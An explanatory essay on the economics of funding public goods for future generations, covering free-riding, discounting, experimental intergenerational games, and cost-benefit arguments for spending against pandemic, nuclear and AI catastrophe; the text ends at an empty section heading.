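# Can selfish people be induced to pay for public goods that benefit the long-term future?

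## Why selfish people underfund goods for the future

A good is public if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp, for example, shines for pedestrians who did not pay for it, and just as brightly for the second as for the first. National defence, clean air and scientific knowledge are other standard examples. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying. Many economists have concluded that governments should tax people and provide the goods themselves.

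A long-lived public good is one that people pay for now but that mostly benefits later generations, such as a stable climate, basic research, or protection against catastrophe. Taxation is a less obvious solution for these goods than for other public goods, because the voters who would pay the tax get little of the benefit, and most of it goes to people who can't yet vote or pay. Whether people who care mainly about themselves can still be induced to pay is a question for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and for public economics, the study of taxes and public spending.

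Which goods are public depends partly on technology and law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, radio broadcasts used to be a public good because stations couldn't easily exclude listeners, but digital technology now lets them. Sellers can also tie a public good to a private one. British ship owners often paid for lighthouses through port dues, since ports could turn ships away but no one could stop a passing ship from using the light.

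### A game with ten players

Suppose ten people each have a dollar and decide in private whether to keep it or give it to a common fund. An organiser doubles the fund and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. Each dollar given therefore becomes two dollars for the group, of which the giver gets back 20 cents.

If all ten players give their dollar, each ends up with $2. If only nine give, the tenth ends up with $2.80 by free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A player who gives when nobody else does ends up with 20 cents. Whatever the others do, a player is 80 cents better off keeping the dollar than giving it, so ten selfish players all keep their dollars. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice, even though all ten would prefer that everybody gave.

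The problem gets worse as the group grows. With a thousand players, a giver would get back a fifth of a cent. David Hume had seen this by 1740, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Real players contribute more than the theory predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, contributions typically come to between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. They fall when the same people play repeatedly, but never to zero. Talking face to face beforehand raises them.

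A well-known remedy for free-riding among people who are all present is a binding agreement or a tax. All ten would favour an agreement or tax that required a dollar from each of them, because each would get two dollars of benefit in return.

### When later people get most of the benefit

In a variant of this example, the fund still doubles every dollar, but 60 per cent of the proceeds go to people who are not yet born.

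| | All benefits go to the ten | 60% goes to later people |
|---|---|---|
| A giver gets back, per dollar | 20 cents | 8 cents |
| The ten together get back, per dollar | $2.00 | 80 cents |
| Later people get, per dollar | nothing | $1.20 |
| Each of the ten ends with, if all give | $2.00 | 80 cents |
| Each of the ten ends with, if nobody gives | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The binding agreement would now leave each of the ten with 80 cents instead of a dollar, so selfish players would unanimously vote it down, even though the fund still produces two dollars of benefit for every dollar it takes in. When more than half of that benefit goes to later people, the living as a group get back less than they pay, and no rule for sharing the cost among them can change that.

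Two separate problems lead selfish people to underfund these goods. The living free-ride on one another, and the unborn can neither pay their share nor return a favour. Solving the first problem would not solve the second. Driskill (2015), in *Capitalization, decentralization, and intergenerational spillovers in a tiebout economy*, points out that even if everyone alive honestly reported what roads, parks and other durable public goods were worth to them and paid accordingly, they would still have no incentive to count what those goods were worth to their successors.

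The philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew the same contrast for climate change in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006). He imagined a row of generations that never meet, each of which prefers to pollute regardless of what the others do. If every generation held back, all but the first would be better off. The first would give up cheap energy and get nothing in return, so it has no selfish reason to hold back, and once it pollutes, neither does the second. Penalties and exchanged favours overcome free-riding in many ordinary groups, but they require people who can interact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding, climate change is not a free rider problem for individuals within one generation but "worse than that."

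Gardiner argues that governments answer mostly to people now alive, whose interests call for much smaller cuts in emissions than the interests of all future citizens would. A nation that looked after its citizens for all time would face only the ordinary problem of free-riding on other nations, but Gardiner thinks nations cannot be assumed to do this just because they outlive people.

### How much would be enough

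The standard test of how much of a public good to provide comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954. Since everybody enjoys the same unit of the good at once, one adds up what an extra unit is worth to each person and compares the total with what the unit costs. Provision should rise until the two are equal:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is each person's marginal benefit, the most they would give up for a little more of the good, and MC is the marginal cost. Bergstrom (1993) states in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the rule holds if the taxes that pay for the good do not distort what people do, for instance by discouraging work.

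The formula doesn't specify whose benefits to add up. For a long-lived public good, the sum should include later people's benefits, converted into today's money. Suppose that once people have spent G million dollars on a good, one more dollar brings total benefits worth 4/G dollars, and 60 per cent of this goes to later people. Counting everybody, spending should continue until 4/G equals 1, at $4 million. A binding agreement among the ten living people would leave out later people's benefits and count only 1.6/G, so spending would stop at $1.6 million. Without an agreement, each of them would free-ride on the others and weigh only their own tenth of that benefit, 0.16/G, so giving would stop at $160,000.

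### Discounting

Discounting converts later benefits into today's money. At an interest rate of r a year, a sum B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)ᵗ. The simplest justification is that money can earn a return in the meantime. At 3 per cent, $5.20 grows to about $100 in a century, so $100 a century from now is worth about $5.20 today. At 5 per cent, it is worth about 76 cents.

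Governments discount for other reasons as well. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for British officials, sets a rate of 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years. Two points reflect an expectation that later people will be richer and so will gain less from an extra pound, one point allows for catastrophes and other systemic risks, and the last half point, the controversial part, reflects impatience. The Treasury accepts the argument of the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, that impatience does not ethically justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Officials must therefore repeat the calculation without the half point for projects that last more than fifty years.

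Small changes in the discount rate greatly change the present value of distant benefits. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, recommended 3 per cent for ordinary projects and 1.5 per cent for those that protect society against disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, with both rates declining after thirty years. Under the guidance of February 2026, a benefit a century away counts for about 5 per cent of its face value. Under the proposed rates, it would count for about 8 per cent in ordinary projects and 34 per cent in those that protect against disaster. The report recommended against using any standard rate beyond 125 years, because small errors compound into very large ones. WDEZ, an American broadcaster, reported ahead of the October 2026 budget that the Treasury had said it would cut the main rate to 3 per cent.

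These rates are for a government that intends to give later people some weight. Selfish people ignore what happens to others after they themselves die. Interest still matters to selfish people because it limits how much later people could offer them.

### The commitment problem

In the second version of the game, each dollar contributed costs the living a net 20 cents and gives later people $1.20. If later people repaid 50 cents of that, the living would be 30 cents ahead and later people 70 cents ahead. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Leaving interest aside, any repayment between 20 cents and $1.20 would achieve one.

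Interest limits how far in the future a benefit can come and still repay the living for their loss. At 3 per cent, a payment of $1.20 made more than about sixty years from now is worth less than 20 cents today. At 5 per cent, the limit is about thirty-seven years. Beyond the limit, later people could not cover the loss to the living even by handing over their entire gain. The limit moves further out only if the benefit itself grows, as it may when later people are richer or more numerous.

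The other obstacle is that nobody can hold later people to the bargain. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise that will still be kept when keeping it is no longer in the promiser's interest. By the time later people can pay, the dollar has been spent and the good exists whether they pay or not, so a selfish successor keeps the whole $1.20. The living expect this and do not spend the dollar.

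In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, Rangel (2003) identified the causes of underfunding by looking at cases where they are absent. Shareholders invest for profits that will come after they have sold their shares, because buyers pay more for shares in a company with better prospects. A country club whose members can sell their memberships could work the same way, even though every member enjoys the golf course. Citizens can't sell their place in a country to the next generation, who are born into it. Families can't solve the problem with contracts either, because the law does not let children sign away their future earnings to pay for their upbringing.

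Gardiner's sequence of generations that never meet is a simplification. In an overlapping generations model, young and old live side by side and each cohort gives way to the next. Maurice Allais and Samuelson first proposed this kind of economic model independently, in 1947 and 1958, according to HET Website's *Overlapping Generations*. Overlap lets people deal with their immediate successors, but it is not enough by itself to make selfish people invest in the future. In Rangel's version, people live through youth, middle age and old age, and the middle-aged decide how much to invest in a good that only later generations will enjoy. If that is the only decision anybody makes, selfish people invest nothing, because the benefits they receive depend on what earlier generations did, which they cannot change.

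Giving the living power over their successors' money would not be enough either. Rangel observed that people who will not invest in the future without compensation would also be glad to take the compensation and skip the investment. Whatever makes later people pay must therefore depend on the living having invested.

### How selfish people are

Everything so far assumes strictly selfish people, who care only about their own consumption during their own lives. Most people are better described as mostly selfish, caring chiefly about themselves but a little about others or about how the world goes. A strictly selfish person needs to get the whole cost back in some form, while a mostly selfish person may accept a small loss, so covering most of the cost can be enough.

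Mostly selfish people give partly because they enjoy giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this a "warm glow", a pleasure separate from any good the money does. Andreoni had argued earlier that if donors cared only about the total given, the share of people who give to any one cause should shrink towards zero in a large economy. The warm glow explains why a sizeable share of people still give to charities like the American Red Cross.

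The strength of the warm glow is still open to dispute. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) paired each participant in an experiment with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire, and let the participant give money for books for that child. The experimenters also contributed. When they took a dollar from the participant and added it to their own gift, someone who cared only about the books should have given exactly a dollar less, while someone who also enjoyed giving should have cut back by less than that. Participants cut back by 97 cents when the experimenters' gift was small and by 82 cents when it was large. The researchers estimated that warm glow was less than a twentieth as strong as concern for the child, and it was the only motive for 9 per cent of participants.

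Altruism is close to its weakest toward people living in the year 2200, whereas it is close to its strongest toward one identifiable child in trouble. Warm glow has an advantage with future people because the donor feels it on the day of the gift, however late the benefits arrive. But in Andreoni's model, warm glow depends on the size of the gift and not on what the gift achieves, so it gives a donor no reason to prefer a very valuable long-lived good to a trivial one.

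### Where an inducement could come from

In the second game, the ten players as a group lose 20 cents on every dollar they contribute, while a player acting alone loses 92 cents. An inducement has to cover one of these losses, and it might come from four sources.

Selfish people can have a reason to pay for a public good that benefits the future if the good raises the value of an asset they own and can sell. The asset's price rises today because buyers expect future benefits from owning it, which economists call capitalization. Driskill found that this can work through house prices for public goods that a town provides, but not for those that a national government provides.

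Later taxpayers can also fill the funding gap if a government borrows on their behalf and uses the money to compensate people alive today. This creates another commitment problem, because a later government may refuse to repay the debt or may stop paying for the good.

Today's governments and philanthropists can pay people to do the work or add to what they give. This gives the recipients a selfish reason to contribute, but it leaves open why the government or philanthropist would want to pay.

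The last source is the payer's own share of the benefit. This share is only 8 cents in the game, but it can be much larger when the benefit comes soon, as it might with protection against a pandemic, or when the payer is rich enough to gain a great deal.

Pension systems, carbon taxes, pledge schemes and advance promises to buy vaccines combine these sources in different ways, and they can be compared by asking four questions. One is who pays. The payer may not be the person whose behaviour the scheme is meant to change. For goods that benefit several countries as well as several generations, Sandler (2009), in *Intergenerational Public Goods*, expected coalitions of rich countries to carry more of the burden than coalitions of poor ones.

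Another question is what the payer gets, and whether it would satisfy a strictly selfish person or only a mostly selfish one. A further question is whether the arrangement is sustained by a contract that a court will enforce, a market price, or only the expectation that later people will do as earlier people did. The last question is how far ahead the arrangement reaches. In the ten-player game, the limit was about sixty years at 3 per cent interest, even though later people kept their word.

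## The Intergenerational Goods Game: an experiment on voting and restraint

In the second version of the ten-player game, the living got back 80 cents of every dollar they gave. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which the people who pay get nothing back. They devised the Intergenerational Goods Game, which several research groups have since adapted.

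Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, each worth a little money. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units. If the five together take 50 or fewer, the pool refills to 100 for five new players. If they take more, it does not refill and all later generations earn nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

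Players provide for future generations by leaving units in the pool. A fair share is 10 units, half the maximum a player can take. Hauser and colleagues counted players who took 10 or fewer as cooperators and the rest as defectors.

### Deciding alone

The researchers first let players decide individually, and 68 per cent of them cooperated. Even so, of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a pool. Two pools were left by the third generation and none by the fourth.

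A minority of players caused most of the pools to collapse. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is exhausted. If 68 per cent of people cooperate, the chance that five strangers all cooperate is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent. Slightly more pools than that survived, perhaps because some players took fewer than 10 units, which let others take more.

### The median vote

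In another 20 games, each player proposed how many units everybody should take, and all five then took the median proposal. If the proposals were 5, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everybody took 10 and the pool refilled. If the players had each taken what they proposed, they would have taken 65 units and exhausted the pool.

All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. Hauser and colleagues then made restraint less attractive. The probability that a pool refilled fell by 4.6 percentage points each time they cut the chance of another generation by ten percentage points, and by 14.6 points each time they lowered the limit by ten units. Voters therefore responded more to how much they had to give up than to how likely it was that anybody would benefit.

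Voting helped in two ways. It let three cooperators overrule two defectors, and it led more people to cooperate, 88 per cent compared with 68 per cent without a vote. The researchers attribute the increase to conditional cooperators, people who are willing to hold back if others do too. When people decide individually, a conditional cooperator risks giving up money for a pool that somebody else empties. Voting removes that risk because everybody in the generation earns the same.

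A simple calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that cooperators always choose 10 units, defectors always choose 20, and players are assigned to generations at random.

| Share of cooperators | Chance the pool refills, deciding alone | Chance the pool refills, median vote |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 53% | 99% |
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 16% |

If 68 per cent of players cooperate, as they did without voting, letting the majority overrule defectors raises a group's chance of sustaining the resource from 15 to 81 per cent. The additional players who cooperate under voting raise it to 99 per cent.

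### Why selfish voters would still empty the pool

A strictly selfish player would propose 20 units, because everybody earns the median proposal and proposing 20 can raise the median but never lower it. Suppose the other four proposals are 10, 10, 20 and 20. The fifth player is then pivotal, meaning that their proposal decides whether the pool refills. Proposing 10 instead of 20 saves the pool for everybody who comes later but lowers the player's earnings by 10 units. A selfish player ignores the 80 per cent chance of another generation, because other people will make up that generation.

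In an ordinary public goods game, selfish people would vote for cooperation, as the ten players with a dollar each would. Selfish players in the Intergenerational Goods Game have no such bargain to make, so a generation of them would vote unanimously to take all 100 units. Three selfish players out of five could carry that vote, and the other two could not leave even their own share behind.

Voting lets a considerate majority make selfish players pay, but it gives those players no reason to pay willingly. It also gives the majority some assurance that its own restraint will not be wasted. This depends on most voters being mostly selfish rather than strictly selfish. The argument that mostly selfish people would vote to tax themselves depends on the same condition.

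### When the vote binds only some

Hauser and colleagues also tried a partial vote. Three of the five players voted and had to take the median of their three proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without learning the result. To estimate survival over a longer period, the researchers simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from players' actual decisions. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of the simulated pools survived under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial one.

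The partial vote worked better in any single generation than these figures suggest. A survival rate of 1.5 per cent after 15 generations corresponds to about 76 per cent in each generation, compared with about 99 per cent under the full vote. The partial vote did so badly over 15 generations because one failure ends the game for everybody who comes later.

Hauser and colleagues compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which they described as only partially binding. A country's voters can bind one another but not other countries.

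### An uncertain limit

Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows precisely how many fish a fleet can catch before the stock collapses, or how much warming would cause irreversible damage. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) tested whether voting still works under such uncertainty. They set the limit at 40 units and the chance of another generation at 70 per cent. Some participants knew the limit, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50.

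Without a vote, generations refilled 16.7 per cent of the pools when they knew the limit and 23.1 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a vote, they refilled 87.5 and 84.6 per cent, respectively. Many earlier experiments had found that uncertainty reduces cooperation, but Balmford and colleagues suspect that cooperation without a vote was already too low in their game to fall much further.

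They also simulated what would have happened if people who had decided alone had taken the median of their choices instead.

| Simulated share of generations that refill the pool | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People decide alone and take what they chose | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Same choices, but everybody takes the median | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| People know they are voting | 90.3% | 78.3% |

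When people knew the limit, most of the improvement came from their choosing differently once the outcome bound everybody. When the limit was uncertain, their choices were more spread out, and ignoring the extreme ones accounted for more of the improvement.

Participants also guessed what the others in their group would do. Those who expected others to show restraint were more restrained themselves, as conditional cooperators would be. But people with the same expectations still chose about three units fewer under the vote than without it, so reassurance about what others would do does not explain the whole effect.

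### One person or three

If distrust of contemporaries is a large part of the problem, a person who decides alone for a generation should do better than a group. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, with visitors to a science festival in Montpellier. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In one version, a single player decided for the generation. In the other, three players could each take up to 20 units without consulting one another.

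In the first generation, 97.8 per cent of single players left enough for the pool to refill. In groups of three, 69.9 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10. Bayle and colleagues calculated from the rates of restraint that a pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with single players and 1.7 with groups of three.

Each player could earn at most €9, so a player deciding alone who left half the pool gave up €4.50 for strangers. A strictly selfish player would have taken everything in either version. Hardly anyone deciding alone did this, which suggests that few of these players were strictly selfish, at least with €4.50 at stake.

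Players in groups of three may have expected the others to be greedy and thought holding back was pointless. They may also have told themselves that the others would save the pool, which gave them an excuse to take more. Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected, so they could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

### When the reward comes late

Some long-lived public goods repay the people who fund them, but only after a delay. Kölle and Lauer (2018) studied this in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*. Each student in a group of four received 20 tokens, which they could keep or give to a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four, so a giver got back half of each token given. The experimenters varied whether the money from kept tokens and the money from the fund arrived the next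 day or a year later.

When the money from both the fund and the kept tokens arrived the next day, students gave 9.6 tokens on average. When it all arrived a year later, they gave about the same, 10.2. When only the money from the fund came late, they gave 4.6 tokens, 52 per cent less than when everything arrived the next day. When only the money from the kept tokens came late, they gave 16.4, or 71 per cent more than when everything arrived the next day.

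Standard theory explains little of this. Let δ be what a euro a year from now is worth to a student today. If the fund pays late, giving a token costs 1 and returns 0.5δ. This is always a loss, so a selfish student gives nothing with or without the delay. If the kept money comes late, giving costs δ and returns 0.5, so a selfish student gives only if they value a euro in a year at less than 50 cents today. In separate choices between earlier and later payments, the typical student was far more patient than that.

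About 70 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, regardless of when the fund paid. When it paid late, they expected others to give less, and they gave less for any given contribution by the others. In the published version, *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context*, Kölle and Lauer (2024) found that the delay did not change people's views of how much one ought to give, but that people followed those views less.

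In a second experiment, the researchers had to raise the return on each token by 92 per cent before people gave as much as they did without a delay. This implies that people discounted the fund's benefits at about 50 per cent a year, compared with around 30 per cent in choices that affect only themselves. A scheme that promises selfish people a share of later benefits would have to offer a return well above the interest rate.

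In an experiment framed around climate change, *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) compared a delayed reward with one that never reached the players. Players in groups of six each received €40 and could pay towards a group target of €120. Groups that reached the target secured a bonus of €45 per player, while groups that fell short had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later.

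A selfish player has a reason to pay in the first two versions. If the other five have paid €20 each, paying €20 raises the sixth player's chance of receiving €45 from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, an average gain of €40.50. In the oak-tree version, the same €20 brings the player nothing.

According to *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), a press release from the Max Planck Society, 7 of 10 groups reached the target when the bonus came the next day, 4 of 10 did when it came after seven weeks, and none of 11 did when the bonus was oak trees. Groups paid an average of €108 for the next-day bonus, €83 for the seven-week bonus and €57 for the trees. With so few groups, the difference between the next-day and seven-week results could be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the failure of all 11 tree groups. The tree groups still gave up nearly a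 quarter of their money, and one came within €4 of the target.

*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* tested whether persuasion could restore cooperation in a later version of the climate game. The messages drew players' attention to their own mortality, their power over later people and reciprocity between generations. Cooperation recovered even though the benefits still went to others. Such messages appeal to a wish to be remembered well, which a mostly selfish person may have but a strictly selfish one does not.

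### Representatives and commitments

Citizens seldom vote directly on how much of a resource to use. They elect people to decide, and Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which electing representatives lowered cooperation. The success of the median vote may therefore not carry over to parliaments.

In a 2017 study by Yoshio Kamijo and others, reviewed in Testori and Lo Iacono's *When money is not enough* (2026), groups favoured the sustainable option more often when one member represented the next generation. A more formal version of this idea is to give some citizens an extra vote on behalf of future people. *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019) predicted that this would also change how people with a single vote behave, so the effect could be larger or smaller than the extra votes alone would suggest.

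In the original game, each generation votes again and can use up everything earlier generations saved. *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025) tests a version in which a generation can bind later ones to keep cooperating. Many participants supported this mechanism even though it was costly, and it increased the share of games in which the pool survived. Later generations tended to keep using it. The mechanism addresses part of the commitment problem, but the first generation still pays without being repaid.

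### How far the results carry

The main finding of *Cooperating with the future* has held up. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the study as one of 21 social science experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), and the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a research transparency project, records that the repeat succeeded.

Testori and Lo Iacono's results differ somewhat from the earlier ones. In two experiments with more than a thousand Americans each, groups of four drew from a shared pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In some groups, players knew that a new group would inherit the pool if at least 20 units remained. Knowing this raised the chance of leaving that much by about 21 percentage points, without any vote. The researchers point out that earlier games usually required groups to leave about half the pool, which is much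 harder.

They also offered some players a bonus for taking 5 per cent of the pool instead of 11. The bonus alone had no statistically clear effect on whether enough remained. This is weak evidence against paying selfish people to conserve, because the bonus only made taking 5 per cent worth as much as taking 6.7 per cent, so players still earned much more by taking 11.

The stakes in these games were small. Balmford and colleagues paid online workers 5 cents a unit, so a worker who took a fair share of 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. They cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes makes little difference. But a carbon tax or a pension cut costs a household far more than any of these games did, and people who give up 60 cents for strangers may not give up a tenth of their income.

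The participants were not typical voters either. Many were online workers, and Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to a science festival probably care more about the environment than most people. If so, a real electorate could have a smaller share of cooperators, and median voting leads to restraint only if the middle voter favours it.

The players' successors were not their descendants but other participants in the same study, who would soon earn the same kind of money. Real voters may care more about their own grandchildren than about such strangers, and less about people born two centuries from now.

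Hauser and colleagues offered some evidence from outside the laboratory. Among 128 countries, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after the researchers controlled for income, inequality, education and several other factors. Democracies may still differ from other countries in ways the researchers did not control for. Balmford and colleagues note that progress on climate change has been poor even though democracy is fairly common.

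## Spending against catastrophe: what the living would pay for their own safety

Unlike players in the Intergenerational Goods Game, who gave up money for strangers and got nothing back, people who pay for protection against a pandemic or a nuclear war are buying some of it for themselves. If the living gain more from this protection than they pay, even a strictly selfish population has reason to vote for a tax that funds it, and later generations benefit without anybody having to care about them.

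### What a small cut in risk is worth

Governments put a price on safety using the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some cause, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Because this figure is based on small risks, it does not imply that anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

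American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from how much extra employers must pay people to do dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Workers who want more money for dangerous work are mostly looking after themselves, so the figure is a reasonable guide to what selfish people would pay.

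The United States has about 330 million people. Cutting each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 330,000 deaths on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.3 trillion to people now alive, or $10,000 each.

### The cost-benefit case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk, even if later generations count for nothing. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, an American's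 chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures that would reduce the risk, including prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by less, about 0.055 percentage points, because some people would survive a catastrophe. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

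| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Part that goes to Americans now alive | $517 billion | about $6.4 trillion |

Even on the cautious assumptions, the living get back $1.29 for every dollar they spend, so selfish voters would support the programme. The comparable return in the second version of the ten-player game was 80 cents.

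The weakest step is the claim that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which rests on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend the claim as modest because the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand ways the decade might go. With the more realistic value of life and discount rate, the benefits to people alive today would cover the programme's cost if it prevented a catastrophe in one of every 3,200. But if Ord's estimates were ten times too high, a cut of 0.1 points would remove more than half of the total risk.

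Part of their case relies only on the kinds of disaster that have happened before. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1 per cent, and cutting it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on their list cost less than that.

### How much to spend against AI risk

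The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to AI. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, society chooses what share of its income to spend over ten years on reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everybody. Spending x reduces the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the main case, Jones sets the risk at 1 per cent and assumes that money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year, and gives no weight to later generations. Society spends until the safety bought with another dollar is worth no more than the consumption given up.

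Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In January 2026, Jones was still recommending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

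However, the 15.8 per cent figure does not follow from the assumptions. Spending a year's income of $56,000 per person would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish society facing a 1 per cent risk should spend nothing. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units in the March 2025 version, where one unit of income is ten years' worth but a life is valued at 180 times a single year's consumption. This makes life ten times too valuable relative to the money spent.

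With the units matched, the shares that Jones reports for risks of 0.5 and 1 per cent apply instead to risks of 5 and 10 per cent:

| Risk if society spends nothing | Best share of GDP, as Jones reports it | Best share with units matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

Spending 1 per cent of GDP becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.6 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Selfish people who accept those estimates have reason to spend heavily, but those who think the risk is 1 per cent do not, unless safety spending works better than Jones assumed.

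Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk. A lab that did safety research first and then resumed development could cut this to 8 per cent, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Almost any selfish person would accept that trade, but it is available only if safety research is productive enough.

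### When selfish people would take the gamble

Self-interest can also favour taking a risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long people should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from another year of AI is worth about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 per cent. On these figures, they should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the gain and the loss are equal.

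How long people would run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses value as they get richer. If doubling their consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, they would run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling their consumption cuts that value to a quarter, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 per cent richer and had accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the AI carried a 2 per cent risk each year, neither group would start running it.

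People would accept more risk for a longer life than for more money, because extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. In a second model, Jones treated the risk as a single gamble at the outset. People in the more cautious group would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent in return for unlimited consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, raising their life expectancy from 100 years to 200, they would accept 29 per cent.

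*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), counts only people who already exist. They can expect to live about 40 more years, or about 1,400 if superintelligent AI cured ageing and kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability p of annihilating everyone, it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below 97 per cent.

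That figure is for someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. For someone who discounts later years at 3 per cent, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. Even when the risk is below the limit, Bostrom often favours delaying the launch if safety research is steadily reducing the risk, though usually by a few years at most.

These results are compatible with spending on safety, since people willing to accept a 5 per cent risk for a great reward would still pay to reduce it to 4 per cent. But the results also show that selfish people will not always choose the safer path and will disagree. Poorer people gain more from growth, so they have reason to accept more risk. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

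### What concern for later people would add

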